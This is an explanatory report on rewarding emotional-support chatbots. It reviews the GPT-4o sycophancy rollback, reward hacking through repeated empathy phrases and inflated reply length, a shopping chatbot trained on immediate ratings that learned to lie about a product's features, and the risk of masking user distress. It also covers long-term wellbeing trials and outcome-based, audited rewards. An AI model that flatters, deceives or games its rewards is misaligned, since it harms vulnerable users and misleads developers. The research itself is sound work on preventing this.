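The best-known failure involving approval occurred in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using, after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

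The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had found the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI did not report a comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

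The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt "slightly off". The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called that decision wrong. Such trials measure thumbs up and down, among other things, so the company was partly checking the update with the same kind of approval it had just rewarded.

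After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give expert testers' impressions more weight. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, attributes the episode to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would be an improvement, but people can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that does them no good.

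Some objections to the study by Williams and colleagues do not apply to this episode. The users were real, the model was one of the leading commercial systems of its time, and OpenAI had several layers of testing. The outcome was milder than in the simulations, and the company reversed it within days.

But a reward for approval can favor different replies from a reward for low expressed distress. If the woman with the debt writes that the collector is persecuting her, and the chatbot agrees with every word, she may press thumbs up while her messages get angrier. A reward for approval would then reinforce a reply that a reward for calm would penalize. A reward for calm would instead favor flattery or false promises that calmed her, as well as replies that made her stop talking. The GPT-4o update is therefore good evidence that user feedback can contribute to false comfort, but little can be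 learned from it about how often a reward for calm would produce masking.

### Repeated kindness and longer answers

Systems rewarded directly for empathy have shown smaller signs of the same problem. In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to question simulated patients. A second model scored each reply from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy, information gathering and empathy. Early in training, the researchers noticed a few cases in which the model repeated empathetic statements that raised its empathy score but contained little information.

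They responded by adjusting how much each quality counted and by adding vetoes. A negative score for safety now gives a reply the lowest possible reward, −1, whatever its other merits, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy gives −0.75. Without a veto, the reward is a weighted average of the eight scores, divided by 5 so that it runs from −1 to 1. Safety has a weight of 1 and empathy 0.5, and all eight weights add up to 6.2. A reply with top marks for empathy and zero for everything else therefore earns

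(0.5 × 5) / (5 × 6.2) ≈ 0.08

and one with top marks for both safety and empathy earns about 0.24. Kindness alone no longer pays well.

Lai and colleagues report that later checks confirmed the improvement. They found the problem by reading about 50 high-scoring conversations a day, a useful precaution because the problem could not be seen in the score. Removing empathy and humility from the reward made the model communicate worse, so rewarding empathy also did some good.

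*Echo-N1*, which describes the empathetic chatbot that infers a profile of each user, reports another problem with one of its reward models, which gave each reply a single score. On a test set, this model picked the preferred of two replies 98% of the time. But when it was used for training, the chatbot's replies quickly grew to the maximum length, whatever their quality. The reward model had learned to favor length because the preferred replies in its own training data were usually longer.

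The team also trained a judge that reasoned in writing about what the user needed, compared the chatbot's reply with a good reference answer, and gave a reward only if the chatbot's reply was better. On the same test set, this judge was right 93.3% of the time under a stricter rule, which required it to choose correctly whichever reply came first. When trained with this judge, the chatbot improved gradually and its replies did not grow uncontrollably long. Adding reference answers to the single-number model also helped, but only delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000.

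The judge with the lower measured accuracy was thus the better one to train against. The chatbot trained with it succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the model it started from succeeded in none. This result calls for some caution because the same outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the reference answers for training and judged the test conversations.

The developers wanted empathy in both cases, but training produced long replies in one and repeated kind phrases in the other, which were easier to learn. Neither behavior is a form of masking.

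### The experiment that is missing

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that rewarded a chatbot for how users sound and separately recorded how they feel. Without both measures, researchers cannot tell whether training has produced masking.

The experiments on approval could not have detected users hiding their distress. In therapy talk, the conversation ended after a single reply, so simulated users had no later message in which to hide it. The booking and action-advice users did write again, but the researchers recorded their satisfaction and behavior, not any distress they kept private. Meta and OpenAI recorded real people's reactions without separately measuring how they felt.

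Some projects come closer to rewarding lower distress because they reward a change in mood. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) includes a chatbot trained on a language model's judgments of a simulated help-seeker. After each turn, the model chose between "feels worse", "feels the same", "feels better" and "the issue has been solved", and the researchers averaged ten such judgments. This resembles a distress score, although the last option also gives credit for dealing with a cause. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) observes that methods of this kind typically optimize a single measure of the user's state. Researchers cannot tell from a single measure whether felt distress has changed along with expressed distress.

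RLVER keeps a simulated character's feelings separate from its words, but it rewards the chatbot based on those feelings. Wang and colleagues also built a harder-to-please character, but they designed it to be guarded rather than having it learn this from the chatbot's replies.

The most promising tool is *EmoHarbor* (2026), which divides a simulated user into three parts. A "Thinker" updates the user's private interpretation, emotions and goals after each reply, a "Talker" puts that state into words, and an "Evaluator" with access to the full private record judges the chatbot's support. *EmoHarbor* uses this setup to test chatbots, but researchers could adapt it by training a chatbot with only the Talker's tone as the reward and tracking the emotions that the Thinker records.

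Even then, the simulated user would hide distress only if the language model playing it behaved as people do when a listener seems bored or alarmed. If researchers instructed it to say less after an unsympathetic reply, they would build in the result they were looking for. If they gave it no such tendency, they might wrongly conclude that the danger was small. They would need to compare its behavior with real people's before trusting either result.

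Developers may also find masking harder to notice than flattery. Anyone who reads a transcript can see that a chatbot has called a bad plan clever, and OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's excessive flattery within days. A conversation in which distress is masked might contain only a polite reply, a helpline number and a user who says thanks.

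## Whether comforting chatbots leave people better off weeks later

A user's calm at the end of a chat is weak evidence of how they will feel a month later. In trials by several research teams that followed users for weeks, general-purpose chatbots often made people feel better for a while without improving their well-being. Chatbots designed as therapy have better results, though most trials of them were short.

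### Adjusting warmth inside one model

Kirk and her coauthors wanted to vary how much a chatbot acts like a friend while changing as little else about it as possible. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, describe how they did this with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model:

1. They had language models write thousands of examples in which a user's message had two possible replies. One reply was "relationship-seeking", with humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience or personal interest in the user. The other was formal and detached.
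2. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. An algorithm searched for one more list, called a steering vector, to add to those numbers at a single layer. Adding it made the friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely.
3. The researchers multiplied the vector by a setting, λ, before adding it. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is at its warmest and at −1 at its coldest. The trial used these three settings and the two halfway between them.

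Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can override them by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this midway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

Steering did not isolate warmth completely, because the warmer versions were also more sycophantic. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

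### Four weeks of conversations

The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a warmth setting and either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. They also randomized whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of those who started the conversations, 91% reached the last one.

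| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | +2.53 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.34 points out of 100 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 points out of 100 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

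Only people who discussed emotional topics rated their mood before and after each conversation. The measure of emotional health combines questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being with a few questions about loneliness. The effect on this measure plausibly lies between −0.05 and +0.05, so the trial was large enough to detect even a small benefit. A developer who chose between these versions by users' mood after a chat would have picked a warm one, even though people who used a warm version for a month were no better off than those who used a cold one.

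The mood benefit of the warm versions shrank over the month, and so did their appeal. In the first session, people rated them about 11 points more engaging than the cold versions. By the twentieth, the gap was about 4 points, a drop of 62%. About half of the drop happened because people tired of warmth, with ratings of the warm versions falling by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from ratings of the cold versions, which rose by 0.19 points per session.

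Meanwhile, people became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues call this "separation distress" and compare the combination of falling liking and rising sadness to dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. They estimate that 23% of participants fitted this pattern, and that one more person would fit it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. These figures probably overstate the danger. Participants fitted the pattern if their liking fell and their sadness rose by any amount, however small. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sorry to lose a pleasant routine without depending on it.

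Moderate warmth, at λ = 0.5, was the most appealing setting and also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. Training on users' approval could push models closer to 0.5, since people like that setting most at first.

A chatbot's memory had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, or on how much they liked the chatbot. In a five-day trial with 992 people who asked for relationship advice, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026, *Tailored to you*) similarly found that how close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

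### Emotional topics and the comparison that was not randomized

People whom Kirk and colleagues assigned to emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month than people who debated policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, so the average person in the emotional group did better than about 48% of the policy group.

Talking about feelings may have done a little harm, or debating policy a little good. To find out which, the researchers used a second trial, in which 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot once and answered the same questionnaires about a month later. Compared with this group, people who had debated policy for a month had better emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations, while people who had discussed their feelings were no different. This suggests that the emotional conversations mainly failed to help, rather than causing harm.

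But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected their emotional health. The main trial also had no group without a chatbot, so its result of 0.00 shows that warm versions did no better than cold ones, but not whether either was better than no chatbot.

### Advice that people followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a chatbot's advice improves people's lives. They had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

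Their well-being was no higher than the hobby group's. It was slightly lower right after the conversation, by 0.09 on a standardized scale, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may therefore be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better.

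A single 20-minute conversation is unlikely to change someone's well-being for weeks, and this trial also lacked a group without a chatbot. Its immediate result is still a problem for rewarding low distress at the end of a chat, because that reward would favor changing the subject to hobbies. Talking about hobbies left people no worse off weeks later, but participants mostly brought fairly mild problems. If a chatbot got the woman with the $9,000 debt talking about her garden, she might well feel better that night, but she would still have to answer the collector's letter.

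### Agreement that people preferred

A comforting reply can also affect people outside the conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one of them, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to it.

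People reported these intentions right after one conversation, so nobody knows how many apologies the endorsement actually prevented. Neither version of the chatbot was neutral, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving one pushing people toward apologizing.

For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic chatbot made people feel better after conversations than the neutral one did, but their emotional well-being over the three weeks was no greater. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent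 as much time with others.

The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers chose topics on which agreement was especially likely to do harm. Still, when 500 people in another of their experiments tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

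### Loneliness after two weeks and after four

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, though many used it for less. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, people became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

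People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and they socialized less with other people. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for people's scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. The researchers randomly assigned some people to discuss personal topics, which had a tiny effect. With equal time spent, these people finished 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than people who chose their own topics, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

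According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers there assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Freeland Fisher writes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that both the chatbot and the fellow student generally made people feel good at the time.

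This is the clearest case in which momentary relief did not lead to greater well-being later. The chatbot did comfort students, but after two weeks it had done no more for their loneliness than writing a sentence in a journal. New students may be a special case, because a fellow student they text could become a friend. The chatbot's failure may also be specific to loneliness, which is a lack of human company. Good advice might help more with a debt or an anxious habit.

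### Chatbots built for therapy

The best-known favorable evidence comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published a randomized trial with 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks and could continue for another four. The others went on a waiting list and got access after the trial.

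After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, on a scale from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. The difference between the groups was large both times, at roughly 0.85 to 0.9 standard deviations. Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot.

News reports often repeated Dartmouth's figure that depression symptoms fell by 51% among Therabot's users. That figure is the change from the start of the trial, and people on the waiting list improved too. After eight weeks, their symptoms had fallen about half as much as those of Therabot's users, so about half of the users' improvement would probably have happened without Therabot.

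A waiting list is also a weak comparison. People on it know they are not getting treatment and may put off other efforts to feel better, while people with a new chatbot expect it to help. The trial therefore can't show whether Therabot's methods were responsible or whether a month of friendly attention from any chatbot would have helped as much. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be at risk or Therabot gave an inappropriate reply. Many commercial products don't have such supervision.

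An earlier trial used a somewhat harder comparison. In 2017 Kathleen Fitzpatrick and colleagues assigned 70 students to two weeks with Woebot, a scripted chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, or to an electronic book about depression. Depression fell only in the Woebot group, although anxiety fell in both.

Pooled results show smaller benefits than Therabot's. Zhong and colleagues (2024) combined 18 randomized trials of therapy chatbots, with 3,477 participants in total, and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. Three months later, neither benefit was detectable. Most of these chatbots were older and simpler than Therabot, so newer ones may do better. Luettgau and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that researchers had not yet agreed on how well purpose-built tools work in the long term.

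Therapy chatbots may help more than general companions do because they teach skills that people can use after the conversation ends. But the trials differ in other ways that could produce the same contrast. Therabot's users began with serious symptoms and so had plenty of room to improve, whereas Kirk and colleagues recruited from the general population. The Therabot trial also compared its chatbot with a waiting list, while Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with colder versions. A fair test would randomly assign people with similar symptoms to a therapy chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or neither.

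Feeling close to a chatbot isn't necessarily a bad sign. Therabot's users got better, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

All of these trials relied mainly on self-reports, so liking a chatbot could have improved people's answers. The questionnaires are still better evidence than a last message to the chatbot, because people answered them for researchers and nobody was training the chatbot to improve the answers. Kirk and colleagues also observed one behavior. At the end of the month, participants could finish at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Saying goodbye, which 44% did, is evidence of attachment or politeness but not of better health.

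### What engagement metrics record

Companies rarely run trials like these on every version of a chatbot, but they do calculate engagement metrics from usage records. Session length is the time or number of messages in a conversation. Return visits count how often someone comes back, and retention is the share of new users still active after a set period, such as 30 days. These figures cost almost nothing to collect and don't require surveying users. But as Anderson and colleagues point out, platforms rarely observe whether a conversation helped with the problem that brought the user there.

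People may return to a chatbot because it helps them. Therabot's users spent more than six hours with it on average, and therapy usually takes repeated practice. People may also return out of habit. This might be true of some of Kirk's participants, who found the chatbot less engaging but were sadder to lose it. Or people may return because the problem is still there and the last reassurance has worn off.

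A developer who sees only that sessions have become longer also can't tell whether people are more or less lonely. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people assigned to the more expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who typed. For the same amount of use, the voice users were slightly less lonely, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

An invented example shows how retention can reward a chatbot for leaving problems unsolved. Suppose 100 people ask each of two chatbots about a debt. Whichever chatbot they use, 20% of those who arrange a hardship plan come back the next month, compared with 50% of those who don't. The first chatbot helps 50 people arrange a plan, so its retention is

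(0.20 × 50) + (0.50 × 50) = 35 people out of 100

The second soothes everyone but helps only 10 people arrange a plan, so its retention is

(0.20 × 10) + (0.50 × 90) = 47 people out of 100

A company that released whichever version kept more users would choose the second, even though 40 more of its users would still have no plan for their debts.

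## Whether feedback can be made hard to satisfy by masking

A company that ranks its chatbots by retention can choose the one that leaves more debts unresolved. To avoid this, the company would need to reward a measure that a chatbot cannot easily improve by masking distress. Researchers have proposed or tested several such measures. Each blocks some kinds of false success, but a model in training could still find ways around it.

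### Judging a conversation by what happened afterwards

The simplest check on false comfort is to ask people again later. Anderson and colleagues recommend opt-in follow-ups after days or weeks. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate a chatbot, and would train on them only after validating them. Such a follow-up would detect reassurance that had worn off by the next morning. It would detect the hidden panic of the woman with the $9,000 debt only if she answered the survey more frankly than she had answered the chatbot.

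Waiting for real outcomes slows training, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. Normally an evaluator rates a conversation as soon as it ends and has to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot's own words influence that guess. In *RLHS*, a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this simulated outcome.

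They tested this mainly on shopping advice. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three models have it. Buying the cheapest suitable model scores 1, buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable one scores −1. Suppose none of the three is suitable, but the chatbot says one is, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true. She expects a result of

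0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An honest answer would lead her to buy nothing, which scores 0, so the lie gets the higher rating if she rates the answer immediately. Once she learns that the television lacks 8K, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer still scores 0.

When the team trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while customers' real results fell below zero. The team then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained by one of the two methods.

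| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer could have learned almost nothing about which chatbot was better from customers' satisfaction right after the chat. That satisfaction was related to customers' real results only for the chatbot trained on hindsight. This is what Goodhart's law would suggest, since the other chatbot had learned to raise immediate satisfaction directly.

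The outcome of a conversation about distress is harder to simulate than the outcome of a purchase. A television's resolution does not depend on what the chatbot said about it, so the simulator can ignore the sales talk, and the chatbot gains nothing by misrepresenting the resolution. To predict whether the woman will write to her card company, a simulator would have to read the conversation, because it affects what she does. A rousing pep talk might then lead the simulator to predict that she will act when a real person would not.

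Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model on real follow-ups to predict outcomes partway through a conversation. This would provide a reward much sooner, but the prediction would be another proxy a chatbot could exploit.

Real follow-ups can also give a chatbot credit for things people would have done anyway. In the two-week diary study by Quan and colleagues, participants reported in the evenings whether they had tried the chatbot's suggestions. Of 44 answers, 24 described a good result and 5 a partial or mixed one. Eight people had not tried the suggestion, three could not remember it, and four had already intended to do what the chatbot suggested. A developer can largely correct for this by randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing their outcomes.

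### Following up people who leave

Delayed surveys miss people who have stopped using the chatbot. Quan and colleagues recruited 24 people, but five withdrew, and the results describe only the 19 who stayed. In the shopping experiment, customers who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of buying a suitable television would not have been penalized.

Missing answers can reverse a comparison between two replies, such as asking the woman about the collector's letter and soothing her. Suppose each reply goes to 100 people like her, all starting with distress at 8 out of 10. A week later, among those asked about the letter, 75 are at 4 and 25 are at 8, for an average of 5. Among those soothed, 20 are at 4 and 80 are at 9, for an average of 8.

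The chatbot asks people how they feel when they next open the app. Only 15 of the 75 people who now have a repayment plan answer, because most of them don't need to return. Of the 25 who are still struggling, 20 answer. Among the people the chatbot soothed, all 20 who feel better return, but 70 of the 80 who feel worse have given up on it.

| When and whom the developer asks | Drop after the opening reply | Drop after the soothing reply |
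|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at the end of the chat | 0 | 4 |
| People who return within a week | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Returning users plus a random sample of the rest | 3 | 0 |

Waiting a week is not enough, because the developer would still prefer the soothing reply. To correct this, the developer contacts a random sample of the people who did not return, perhaps by email, and weights their answers to represent that whole group. After the soothing reply, the 30 people who returned average 5.67 and the 70 who did not average 9. The true average is therefore 8, so the developer now prefers the opening reply.

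Some people will ignore the email too. If a fifth of all users never answer, the true average on a scale from 0 to 10 could fall anywhere in a 2-point range, which is larger than most effects a developer would hope to detect. Paying people to answer reduces this problem, but pressing someone who has chosen to leave is intrusive, and someone else may read an email about their debt. Asking permission before the first conversation respects people's choice and prevents the chatbot's replies from influencing who agrees, but those who agree may still differ from those who refuse.

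### Measures that fail in different ways

A developer could also ask about symptoms, sleep, missed work, contact with other people and whether the original problem has changed. Additional measures help most when different things distort them. In the earlier numerical model, masking varied twice as much as relief, so relief accounted for one fifth of a high-scoring reply's advantage. Suppose the developer averages five measures with the same proportions. If their distortions are independent, they partly cancel out, and relief's share becomes

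1 / (1 + 4/5) ≈ 0.56

But if all five are questions about mood, a user's wish to seem fine can distort every answer. If the distortions correlate at 0.8, relief's share is only

1 / (1 + 4 × (0.8 + 0.2/5)) ≈ 0.23

Five mood questions are therefore hardly better than one. A record that the card company has accepted a hardship plan would add more information, because the user's politeness can't change it. A chatbot could still exploit that measure by pushing people into plans they can't afford, so the developer would also need to check whether they kept up the payments.

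Another approach is to score what the chatbot does as well as how the user feels. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between soothing a user, offering a different interpretation, and endorsing the user's own account of what happened and who was to blame. Two language models scored almost 9,000 replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit posts. GPT-5.6 soothed more when told to act as either a friend or a therapist. But it endorsed more and reinterpreted less as a friend, and endorsed less and reinterpreted more as a therapist.

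Ordinary raters found the two styles about equally helpful. They noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, whereas the language models' judgments largely matched the clinicians'. Helpfulness ratings would therefore not have revealed an important difference. Chi and colleagues examined only first replies and did not measure whether anyone felt better. A chatbot rewarded for offering new interpretations might also learn to put a glib positive interpretation on everything.

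Bodily sensors mostly track arousal, which can rise or fall as someone feels better, so they give an ambiguous signal of distress even though they seem harder to fool than measures based on words. In the study by Quan and colleagues, people who began a session anxious reported that their mood improved by 1.9 points on a nine-point scale while their arousal fell by 0.5. Among those who began dejected, mood improved by 1.2 points and arousal rose by 0.8. The study used self-reports rather than sensors, but a system that treated higher arousal as distress would have classed the dejected people as getting worse, even if its sensor measured arousal perfectly. Sensors would also give the developer a continuous record of users' bodies, which is a large loss of privacy.

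### Rewarding a chatbot for finding out

A developer can also reward a chatbot for learning what is wrong instead of for calming the user. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, did this with a small Google model. In an intake interview, a clinician learns a new patient's history and forms a provisional diagnosis. The simulated patients withheld important facts until the model built trust or asked the right question. A second model then graded the interview:

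reward = 3 × clinical score − safety penalties − procedural errors

The clinical score ran from 0 to 1. About half of it depended on diagnosis and management, so the model couldn't score highly by being kind while missing the problem. Recommending a dangerous treatment lost the model 3 points, enough to cancel out a perfect interview, and missing a critical question lost it 1.5.

Thirty-two psychiatrists then played patients, and 15 others scored the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview. The trained model scored higher than the original in 46 of 60 pairs. Its list of possible diagnoses was appropriate in 68% of interviews, compared with 33% for the original. The psychiatrists playing patients also rated it as more empathic, at 3.39 out of 5 compared with 2.89, even though it asked more questions.

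The model still left out at least one critical question in 61% of simulated interviews, down from 97%. In 256 cases designed to provoke failures, it underestimated the urgency of an emergency 12.9% of the time, down from 30.5%. The remaining failures often involved patients who hid a crisis behind an ordinary physical complaint. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the model's output can't catch such a failure, because the model has failed to ask a question and the text it did produce contains nothing harmful.

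This kind of reward could also change which reply a developer prefers in the debt conversation. Suppose the developer still rewards the drop in distress that night but adds points for finding out three facts: what the letter demands, when payment is due and what the woman can afford each month. The soothing reply earns 4 points for calm but brings out none of the facts, while the opening reply earns no points for calm but brings out all three. At 1 point per fact, the soothing reply scores 4 and the opening reply 3. At 2 points per fact, the opening reply scores 6 and the developer prefers it.

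A model can exploit such a reward by asking pointless questions. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained against a language-model judge learned to ask unnecessary clarifying questions and needlessly repeat details of the conversation. Rewarding a fixed list of useful facts, instead of the number of questions, reduces this problem. Lai and colleagues scored each reply and also rewarded the final diagnosis, giving 1 point if it was correct and half a point if it was partly correct.

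A long interview can also wear people out. When psychiatrists played the patients, the trained model took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original. Someone in a panic might give up long before then. Schmidgall and colleagues also warn that a model rewarded for overcoming patients' guardedness could learn manipulative shortcuts. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that rewards that adapt to the stage of a conversation can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive.

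### Simulated users who hold back

Each simulated patient in the intake study had a hidden mood and a hidden degree of candor (for example, truthful, withholding or inclined to downplay). As in the simulator that Wang and colleagues used, a language model updated both after each reply and before writing the patient's next words, so a developer could score the mood separately from the words.

*EmoHarbor* provides some evidence that information about a user's inner state helps a language model rate conversations as the user would. Fifty people talked to chatbots about their own problems and rated the conversations, producing 183 usable transcripts. When the model Qwen3-235B judged mood improvement from the transcript alone, its scores correlated with people's own ratings at 0.43. When it also had a profile of the user and an account of the user's internal state, the correlation rose to 0.61.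 However, another model's safety ratings matched people's less closely when it had this extra information. The researchers selected participants in stable psychological condition, so the results may not apply to people in crisis.

*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) explains that developers use simulated users partly because human role-players are expensive and tied to predefined scenarios. But simulated users tend to be too cooperative. They explain their problems clearly and soon feel reassured. For *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced counselors to play difficult clients. They used these sessions to build a simulated user who gives short answers, rejects suggestions, reveals little and can become more upset.

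Almost all of the 17 chatbots tested did much worse with this user than with a cooperative one. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but its score for improving the user's mood was only 1.52 out of 5, a drop of 69%. The simulator's design partly accounts for the low scores. On each turn it had a 30% chance of being forced into a worse emotional state, so only about 3% of ten-turn conversations would avoid this. The test can therefore be used to compare how well chatbots cope with resistance, but not to measure how much they would help a resistant person.

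Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on example conversations that GPT-5.4 had held with both cooperative and difficult users. Its score for mood improvement on the difficult test rose from 1.10 to 1.42. Training on cooperative users alone raised it to 1.30, and on difficult users alone to 1.26. But Wang and colleagues got worse results when they trained a model with a harder-to-please character, possibly because their model had to discover good replies by trial and error, while Yang and colleagues' model could copy a stronger model's replies.

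A chatbot can also learn the quirks of a simulator. In the intake study, the trained model's advantage, relative to how much the scores varied, was about three times as large with simulated patients and an automatic grader as with psychiatrists in both roles. Across the 60 cases, the gains in simulation had almost no correlation (0.09) with the gains psychiatrists saw. Simulation correctly showed that training had helped overall, but not which patients it had helped.

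### Disclosure without a penalty

Users have less reason to hide distress if showing it has no bad consequences for them, and a chatbot has less reason to discourage disclosure if disclosure doesn't lower its reward. Suppose the woman begins with a neutral question about interest rates, and a program rates her distress at 4. When the chatbot asks a good question, she admits that she is panicking, which raises the rating to 8, and she ends at 6. A reward based on the change from start to finish penalizes the chatbot by 2 points because she revealed distress she already had.

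Measuring from the peak of 8 would instead give the chatbot 2 points, but it could then earn rewards by frightening people before soothing them. It is safer to ask the woman for a private rating before the conversation starts, as Quan and colleagues did. If she rates her distress at 8 beforehand and 6 afterwards, the chatbot earns 2 points whether or not she mentions the panic during the chat. The ratings must stay hidden from the chatbot, or it could learn to treat people differently based on their ratings.

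Users also need to know who will read their answers and what would trigger an alert. Privacy could greatly change those answers, as anonymity did when American soldiers took mental health tests. But complete anonymity would prevent anyone from helping a person who reports being in immediate danger. A developer can't honestly promise that disclosure will never have consequences, but it can explain the exceptions before asking.

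People also need a way to complain. Quan and colleagues let participants correct the chatbot after rating its understanding poorly. Participants did so in only 4% of sessions, but their mood fell by an average of 0.27 points in those sessions and rose by 0.56 in the others, so the corrections helped identify conversations that had gone badly. A chatbot rewarded for receiving fewer corrections could learn to discourage people from making them.

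### An audit that training never touches

A developer can keep one good measure out of the reward and use it as an audit. For example, researchers could privately ask a random sample of users about their distress and sleep a week after a conversation. If the rewarded score improves by 3 points from one version to the next and the audit score improves by only 0.2, the developer should suspect masking or short-lived relief.

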